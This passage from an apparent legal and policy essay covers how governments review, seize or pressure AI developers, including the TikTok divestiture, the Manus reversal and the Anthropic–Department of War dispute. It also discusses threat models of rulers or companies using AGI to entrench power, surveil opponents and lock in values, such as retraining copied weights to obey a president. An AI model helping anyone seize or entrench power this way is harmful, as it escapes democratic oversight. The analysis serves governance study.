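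The federal appeals court in Washington held in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) that it could hear the company's constitutional claim. According to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, the court found that because Ralls already owned the wind farms, the government should have told it about the planned action, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court did not give the wind farms back, and the two sides settled in 2015.

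The ruling would be of limited help to the buyer of an AI company. The government does not have to share classified evidence, as Morgan Lewis points out, and the most important evidence in a dispute over AGI could well be classified. A bidder that the president blocks before the purchase would also struggle to show that it had lost any property.

### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

Broadcom, then based in Singapore, made a hostile bid of about $117 billion for the American chipmaker Qualcomm. It also nominated candidates for a majority of Qualcomm's board, and shareholders were due to vote on them on 6 March 2018. In January, Qualcomm's managers had quietly asked the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to review the bid. Two days before the vote, the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone it. On 12 March, President Trump blocked the takeover and barred all 15 of Broadcom's candidates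 from standing for election.

The committee mainly feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research budget and let the Chinese company Huawei take the lead in 5G mobile technology. An American buyer could have made the same cuts without a foreign investment review. Broadcom completed a planned move of its legal home to the United States on 4 April, about three weeks too late to avoid the order blocking the takeover. The order protected Qualcomm's managers better than a poison pill would have, because shareholders could not remove it by electing new directors.

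### TikTok's year outside the law

In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app from Shanghai with many American users, and later merged it into TikTok. In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, but ByteDance challenged the order in court and the Biden administration chose to negotiate.

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had sold its American operations. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that binding sale agreements were in place. Companies that broke the law faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

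The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The Court accepted that Congress wanted to stop China from using its control over ByteDance to collect Americans' data. Three days later, on his first day back in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law. He issued five such orders, and the last, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), delayed enforcement for another 120 days. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), people suing over the eventual deal say that he never gave Congress the required certification.

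The attorney general sent letters to companies including Apple, Google and Oracle to justify their continued business with TikTok. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) objects that the legal theory behind the letters would let presidents set aside Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever those powers were inconvenient. The companies also had to rely on a president's promise, which a successor might not honour.

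A joint venture took over much of TikTok's American business on 22 January 2026. The table draws on Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a staff memo that Fortune (2025) reported, and Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026).

| What the deal divided | Who has it now |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX (15% each), other new investors (about 5%), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors (30.1%), ByteDance (19.9%) |
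| Board | Seven directors, most of them American, including executives of the three main investors and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance licenses it to the venture, which retrains it on American data in Oracle's cloud |
| User data and content moderation | The joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | American units of TikTok's global business |

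The 2024 law forbids "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" between ByteDance and the American business. The people suing argue that a licence counts as such cooperation. In his order, Trump says the condition is met because the venture controls how the algorithm operates. His reading is defensible if ByteDance handed over one copy and the venture now develops it alone, but continued updates from ByteDance would seem clearly to be cooperation.

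The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sided with the venture in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), which concluded that officials could use TikTok on government devices. The opinion treats ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake as too small for control, but it relies heavily on a letter from the venture's own top lawyer to establish that the venture is independent. In August, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, ended the ban on TikTok on government devices in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026).

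ByteDance had already offered most of the safeguards in 2023, when it proposed to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials inspect its code, with Oracle as a partner. Fortune (2026) finds that the joint venture largely follows that plan and differs mainly in who owns it.

### Golden shares

Instead of blocking a foreign buyer, a government can ask for a golden share, a tiny stake with the right to veto certain decisions. The United States obtained one when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase on 3 January 2025, but his successor, Trump, ordered a new review and allowed it in June under the same law.

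The government's single share in US Steel pays no dividend. Without the government's consent, the company cannot:

- cut or delay the $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised by 2028;
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- move production or jobs abroad; or
- close certain plants, with some exceptions.

The president can also appoint one director. US Steel's charter names Trump personally. He or someone he designates exercises the veto while he is president, and afterwards the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan after the administration made clear it would use the veto.

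A golden share in an AGI developer could give a president a veto over moving the weights abroad or selling them to a rival. The share would outlast the president who negotiated it, so a later administration could block a harmless decision until the company agreed to an unrelated demand.

Chinese state bodies hold similar stakes, usually about 1 per cent, in units of large internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and chose one of its three directors. State investors have also taken stakes in units of Weibo and Alibaba. The American share protects a published list of commitments, whereas the Chinese stakes put an official inside the company who can influence what it shows its users. The Chinese government could pressure these companies without owning anything, so it probably gains more information than power from the stakes.

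### Nexperia's two sets of masters

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, had belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to bar Nexperia from moving assets or replacing managers without permission. He said he feared that its technology and production would leave Europe. The next day, at the request of other Nexperia executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. The court later placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a temporary administrator.

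Court papers showed that American officials had warned the Dutch that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave for Nexperia to escape export restrictions aimed at Wingtech. The minister denied acting under American pressure.

China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's European chips. Carmakers ran short of chips, and China began to allow exports again in November 2025. The minister then suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force.

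The dispute has since moved to courts in China and the Netherlands. At Wingtech's request, a court in the Chinese city of Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang in the Netherlands for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

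The officials appointed by the Dutch court are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they have proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's shares lost more than 70 per cent of their value between the start of 2026 and mid-November.

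Neither government has been able to take the whole company, because each can enforce orders only against the people and factories within its reach. An AGI developer with data centres in two countries could split the same way, but each half might keep a complete copy of the weights.

### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. The company started in China in 2022 and laid off staff there when it moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta bought it for more than $2 billion that December. Chinese authorities began investigating soon afterwards, although Meta insisted that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

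China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on national security grounds in the spring of 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, reportedly issued the order (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*, 2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026).

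Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August. It told some users that it would delete whatever they had created since Meta bought the company (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). By September the founders were running Manus again, but its future ownership was still unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talks that could make the Chinese internet company Tencent its largest shareholder.

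Moving a company's headquarters abroad therefore doesn't free it from the control of the country where its founders built it. The reversal was also less complete than it appears, because Meta had owned Manus for more than five months before it cut off the data, and its engineers still knew what they had seen in that time.

Other governments have set firmer limits on reviewing past deals. Britain's investment law lets ministers call in a completed deal for review only if it took place on or after 12 November 2020, so they cannot use it to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. But as the Dutch case shows, a government may find an older law that lets it undo such a deal.

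### Who chooses the new owner

The security case against ByteDance was serious. Chinese law requires the company to help the state's intelligence work, and the appeals court that first upheld the 2024 law thought TikTok would try to comply if China asked it to manipulate what Americans saw. Both parties in Congress supported the law. But good reasons for removing an owner don't determine who should replace it, and the law left the president to decide which sale was good enough.

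Vice-President JD Vance valued TikTok's American business at $14 billion, while many analysts had put it at $35 to $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The people suing over the deal allege that the buyers or their leaders had given millions to Trump's political projects or invested billions in his businesses, and that Trump turned down an offer $6 billion higher. The new investors are reportedly paying the government about $10 billion for arranging the deal, including $2.5 billion after it closed (TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal*). The administration says Trump's part in saving the app justifies the fee.

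Some of this has an innocent explanation. Oracle was an obvious buyer because it had been a partner in the 2023 plan. ByteDance and the Chinese government both had to agree to the sale, which ruled out some bidders. A low price also makes more sense if ByteDance earns fees from the algorithm. The accusers own shares in TikTok's competitors or in ByteDance, so they have money at stake. A court may never test their claims. The government has asked it to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit was filed too late and that the plaintiffs have no right to sue, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026).

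The fee is the most troubling part, even if every allegation about the buyers is false. A government that can force a sale, approve the buyer and share in the buyer's gain has a reason to force more sales. New investors took half of the venture, which was worth $7 billion at Vance's valuation and $17.5 to $25 billion at the analysts', an apparent discount of $10.5 to $18 billion. A $10 billion fee would take more than half of that discount.

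Foreign investment review is thus good at preventing foreign control of AI, but it gives the sitting government a large say in which of its own citizens get control instead. The danger depends on who owns the developer. If a president made foreign investors sell their ordinary shares in Anthropic, the founders would still hold a majority of the votes. A developer with a foreign majority owner would have no such protection, and the president could reject buyers until one promised to cooperate.

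Congress could narrow that choice by having an independent trustee run the auction and publish the bids, and by letting the president reject a buyer only for stated security reasons. It would also have to let someone other than the attorney general enforce the deadline, because the 2024 law had strict terms but went unenforced for a year.

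## Government seizure and coercion of private firms, and the legal limits

The American government could seize an AI developer, order it to supply AI on the government's terms, or punish it by taking away business. The law limits all three actions, though not equally. Two courts reached opposite results in 2026 when Anthropic challenged the Department of War. A president cannot use foreign investment review to take an AI developer away from American owners.

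### Wartime seizures

American presidents have taken over private companies many times, mostly during wars and usually temporarily. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917 under a law passed the year before, and the government ran them until March 1920. Congress based the owners' compensation on their average income over the three years before the takeover. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt's government seized dozens of plants, often to stop a labour dispute from holding up production.

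In one of these disputes, Sewell Avery, chairman of the mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to follow the government's orders on a union contract. In April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his office in Chicago. The government returned the business about two weeks later, seized much of it again in December, and gave it back in October 1945. Avery then ran the company until 1955.

Seizures of this kind temporarily suspended the owners' control. The government took day-to-day authority, but shareholders kept their shares and most managers kept their jobs. A short seizure of an AI developer could have a more lasting effect, because officials could copy the model weights before they left.

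### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on seizure began with a strike that steelworkers had called for 9 April 1952. President Truman feared that the strike would leave American troops in Korea short of ammunition. On the evening of 8 April, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported this to Congress and said he would accept its decision, but Congress did nothing.

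No statute authorised the order. A 1947 labour law allowed Truman to seek a court order delaying the strike for 80 days, but he chose not to. While debating that law, Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures. Truman's lawyers therefore relied on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander-in-chief.

On 2 June 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that only Congress could authorise such a seizure. The dissenters thought a president could act in an emergency to protect defence programmes that Congress had approved, at least until Congress decided what to do. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

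Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. **Congress has authorised the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and the action is unlawful only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
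3. **The action conflicts with what Congress wants**, expressly or by implication. The president can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to the president and that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

Congress's silence can be hard to interpret. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. No statute specifically allowed this, but Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

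### A presidential order to take over an AI developer

Suppose a president orders the Department of War to take over an American AI developer, run its data centres and decide how to train its next model. If an act of Congress allowed this, the order would fall into Jackson's first category. The owners could dispute the compensation and the procedure, but probably not the takeover itself.

Without such an act, the order would probably fall into the third category, because Congress has passed several laws on seizure and attached conditions to each:

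- The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property needed for defence. Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.
- A 1948 law on conscription lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order, but the order must be for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic programme. A general-purpose model doesn't fit that description. A version built only for the military might.
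- A 1934 law lets the president take control of communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Government lawyers might try to stretch this to data centres.

The president's lawyers would probably argue for the second category. They could say that Congress wrote these laws long before anyone could build AGI, so its failure to mention AI developers implies nothing. A court might find this more persuasive if a foreign rival were about to use its own AGI against the United States.

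A developer with the stronger legal case might still win too late. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman seized the steel mills, and the companies got them back in much the same state. In 55 days, officials in charge of an AI developer could copy its model's weights and retrain the copy to obey the president. The developer would need a judge to stop them within hours. The steel companies asked for an emergency order on the first day and didn't get one.

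### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to boost production for the Korean War, as Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) recounts. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it every few years. It gives the president three main powers:

- **Priority orders.** The government can require a company to accept a defence contract and fulfil it before its other orders.
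- **Allocation.** The government can direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. In an emergency, it could probably reserve advanced chips or computing time for defence.
- **Loans and purchases.** The government can lend money, guarantee loans or promise to buy goods so that companies expand production.

A company that wilfully disobeys a priority or allocation order commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for those responsible. The fine would be too small to deter a large AI developer, but the threat of prison might deter its executives.

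It is fairly clear that the government could order a developer to serve the military before its commercial customers, but much less clear that it could order the developer to change what the model does. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A model trained never to refuse a military request may count as something the developer does not supply. The developer could also argue that forcing it to retrain a model is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, but courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

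The government would reply that a duty to accept orders means little if a company can attach whatever conditions it likes. This argument is stronger when the condition exists only in the contract, because the government can then ask for the same model on different terms, and weaker when the company would have to retrain the model. A retraining order also depends on the engineers, who can resign.

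### Emergency powers and the 2026 tariff ruling

A president might turn instead to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which applies after the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority added that Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power with such large economic effects. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

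The same Act lets the president freeze property in which a foreigner has any interest. Foreign investors have bought shares in Anthropic, so a president could try to freeze the company's assets on that basis. The tariff ruling would make judges more sceptical of such a freeze but doesn't rule it out, because the Act explicitly mentions freezing property. A freeze would not give the government ownership of the assets. The Act allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only when the United States is fighting or under attack.

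### The duty to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, usually the property's market value at the time. This also applies to temporary seizures. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the army, which had taken over a laundry during World War II, owed the owners compensation for the customers they lost. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the government had to cover losses from the time it controlled a coal mine, even though the company's managers had continued to run it.

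The government would probably have to pay for copying the weights too, even though the company would still have its own copy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and much of a secret's value comes from keeping it from others.

Compensating the owners of an entire leading developer would cost a huge amount, close to $2 trillion for Anthropic by Tully's estimate. But the duty to pay might not deter a president, because owners usually have to sue for compensation, and a standing federal fund pays court awards without a new vote in Congress. Even if the government pays, a seizure is unlawful if the president had no authority to order it.

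The government might also reduce a firm's value before seizing it, so that it pays less compensation. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a ban on government business cuts its value to $700 billion. If the government then seizes it and pays $700 billion, the shareholders have lost $300 billion. Courts try to ignore any loss of value caused by the planned taking itself, but the owners would have to show that the ban was part of the plan to seize the firm.

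### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Department of War has so far used its position as a customer to pressure Anthropic and has not tried to seize the company. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

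That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

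The dispute came to a head in late February 2026:

- **24 February.** The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Amodei, then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February.** Amodei publicly refused.
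- **27 February.** Trump told every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if it did not help with the changeover. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the label and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally applied the label. The department soon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

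Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether it would have worked. The disputed restrictions were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. An order to drop them would therefore have been easier to defend than an order to retrain the model.

The label threatened much more of Anthropic's business than one agreement. The company estimated that without court protection the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

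### The case for each side

The department's central argument was about who decides how to fight a war. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations and wrote the risk assessment, accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

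Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects that the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

Anthropic replied that the department was free to buy from another supplier but not to label it a threat. The company had no way to access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems, and the department tested each new version before using it. The government's behaviour also made the supposed danger hard to believe. Three days before he ordered the label, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The day after he signed it, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.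 By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the label under the other statute. It mentioned the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld that label by two votes to one.

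| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from a 2010 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
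| Reason for the measures | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late | Sufficient |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority defined the key verbs neutrally. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully, which every AI developer does when it trains a model. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

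The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which the difference in statutes cannot explain. Lin found that criticism in the press was a substantial reason for the measures, citing Hegseth's post about "arrogance" and Michael's complaints about Anthropic's public statements. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington thought the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Both went far beyond protecting military systems, and the government conceded that no statute supported the ban.

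Each court had a good point about the technical risk. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government later stopped defending that claim. The appeals court relied instead on the risk from future versions, which Anthropic would train and the department would eventually need. Testing reduces that risk but may not catch every hidden flaw. But the same is true of every developer's models, so it is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic.

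Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She read the 2018 Act as covering deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

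Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order to all agencies violated the separation of powers under *Youngstown*. She concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to issue the order. Telling agencies what to stop buying is very different from seizing a steel mill, and Jackson's categories may offer little protection against a president who acts through government purchasing.

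The rulings leave the government's wider bans blocked, but the military and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

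### Whether the power to seize is a safeguard

MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought worry less about a company developing AGI than about a government project doing so, partly because the state could take over the company. On this view, laws that made seizure impossible would remove one of the few outside checks on founders who, like Anthropic's, hold most of the votes.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI under their home country's laws while investors worldwide can buy shares in them. People in other countries would then have a stake in the benefits and less reason to fear or sabotage the project. But those shares are worth little if the home government can take the company, so the model is meant to make expropriation less likely while leaving regulation and taxes in place.

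Bostrom's and MacAskill's positions conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom's investors need protection against a government that takes the profits or the whole company for itself. MacAskill's argument requires only that the government be able to stop a company from seizing power. A law could allow intervention against an attempted takeover and still protect shareholders' money. The main disagreement is over whether the company or the government is more likely to abuse AGI, and whether anyone can trust the government to stop at the legal limit.

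Whether a power to seize companies reduces the overall risk depends on how it is designed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's leaders will try to use AGI to entrench themselves. If the president can seize the company at will, seizure might prevent 60 per cent of such attempts, leaving a 4 per cent risk, but add an 8 per cent chance that a president will abuse the power. The total risk is then about 12 per cent, which is higher than with no seizure power. If Congress and a judge must approve first, the delay might mean that seizure prevents only 40 per cent of attempts, leaving a 6 per cent risk, but the chance of abuse might fall to 1 per cent, for a total of about 7 per cent.

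The safeguard may also stop working if, as Forethought warns, a company grows more powerful than its government during an intelligence explosion. The Anthropic dispute shows how a government can come to depend on a developer before then. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude, and other agencies wanted Anthropic's next model even while the government was arguing in court that the company was a risk. If AGI ran payments and defended networks, an abrupt break with its developer could do more harm to the government than to the company.

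That dependence has limits, because the department had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. A government that keeps its own copy needs the developer only for improvements. But when progress is very rapid, an old copy may soon be much less capable than the developer's newest system. Seizure is therefore most likely to work early, when officials have the least evidence that the company is dangerous.

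### When seizure checks an owner and when it entrenches a president

Seizure can check an entrenched owner if Congress has authorised it in advance for defined misconduct, such as using AGI to attack the government, and if a court examines the evidence. Who runs the company afterwards also matters. If the president does, control of the AGI passes from one powerful person to another, who also commands the army. A federal commission might offer little protection, because presidents could probably dismiss its members. A safer arrangement would be a temporary manager who answers to a judge, and a deadline for shareholders or independent trustees to choose a new board.

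A president who seizes an AGI developer without authorization from Congress, on vague security grounds, is more likely to be trying to entrench himself. He could use the AGI to watch opponents and influence the next election, so a president planning a self-coup would have an obvious reason to seize it. The danger is greatest if the officials who would have to enforce a court order against him are already loyal to him. The Supreme Court had no force of its own to make Truman return the steel mills, and he returned them because he accepted its ruling.

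A president may not need to seize a company if several developers compete for government work. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon, and Google agreed to "any lawful purpose" terms in April. If every other supplier accepts the same terms, the president gets nearly unrestricted military use of their AI. The next president could demand different terms and punish a different company, so what the AI is used for could change after each election.

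Congress could separate the power to stop an AGI from the power to command it. In an emergency, officials might be able to halt new training and disconnect the system from military networks for 14 days, while hospitals and other essential services continued to use it. Nobody could copy the weights, retrain the model or give it new tasks until a judge and Congress had approved. A reckless owner would lose much of the advantage of acting quickly, and the president would not gain a new system to use. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody copied the weights during those 14 days.

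## How AGI could slow or speed the loss of power

The evidence on how long rulers, founders and regimes last comes from a world without AGI, where people lost power mainly because they aged and died, their supporters deserted them, they misjudged their situation, their successors wanted different things, or outside rivals defeated them. AGI could weaken each of these causes, though some much more easily than others. AGI could also spread so quickly that nobody keeps an advantage for long.

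### Ageing and death

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Nyrup attributes the rise to longer lives and a lower risk of removal. If AGI speeds up medical research, rulers could live much longer still.

Researchers disagree about how much longer dictators would stay in power if they did not age. According to 80,000 Hours (2018), the economist Bryan Caplan put the chance at 80 per cent that Joseph Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his life-extension programme had succeeded. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

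Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before ageing or illness ends their rule, but Stalin had killed or terrified most of the people who might have removed him. Suppose a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of losing power each year, with 2 points from ageing and illness and 8 from everything else, and so lasts ten years on average. Removing only the risk from ageing and illness raises that average to twelve and a half years, while removing only the other risks raises it to fifty. Longer lives therefore matter most to a ruler whom AGI has already protected from coups.

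### Supporters and information

Obedient AI systems could help rulers keep power by replacing the soldiers and officials who now desert failing rulers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because machines have none of the motives that keep people loyal and automation would leave many citizens redundant and angry. This objection is strong only if developers fail to make AI obey reliably. A machine can obey without feeling loyalty, and angry citizens are less dangerous to a ruler who does not need their work or military service.

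Rulers also fall because people hide the truth from them, and AI may not fix this. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that real opponents are rare. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, it finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. Citizens learn to avoid whatever triggers the system, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. During a banking scandal in Henan province in 2022, Chinese officials reportedly switched depositors' health codes to red to stop them travelling to a protest.

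An AGI could reduce false alarms by investigating everyone it flagged, although Anastasopoulos and Lian think that no amount of computing power can solve the problem. They are right about a single test. But if a second check were also 99 per cent accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would cut 10,000 innocent suspects to about 100, and a third would leave about one. These investigations could become cheap. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with perhaps as much processing power as a human brain. At that price, watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000. If prices fell a hundredfold, it would cost under $900.

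Repeated checks help less when they all rely on the same bad data. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* found that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. Frightened people write little that a system can learn from. More data did not easily solve this. Text from free countries helped, but researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) see limits to what censors can learn from foreign posts. A ruler's AI might even learn the ruler's own propaganda, since *State media control influences large language models* describes how state media affect models' answers through their training data.

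These findings concern systems much weaker than AGI. They suggest that a ruler with AGI would still make mistakes but could survive most of them with loyal armed forces.

### How values could outlast their authors

Regimes usually survive a ruler's death, but the next ruler may have different goals, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could end this source of change. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. They claim that this kind of lock-in is feasible but leave open how likely it is.

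Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government might use AGI to keep a constitution in force. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. Every military and police system would obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AGI, much as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. Engineers would keep copies of the AGI's weights in many places and restart the original whenever they needed to check that later systems had not changed.

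The argument rests on four premises:

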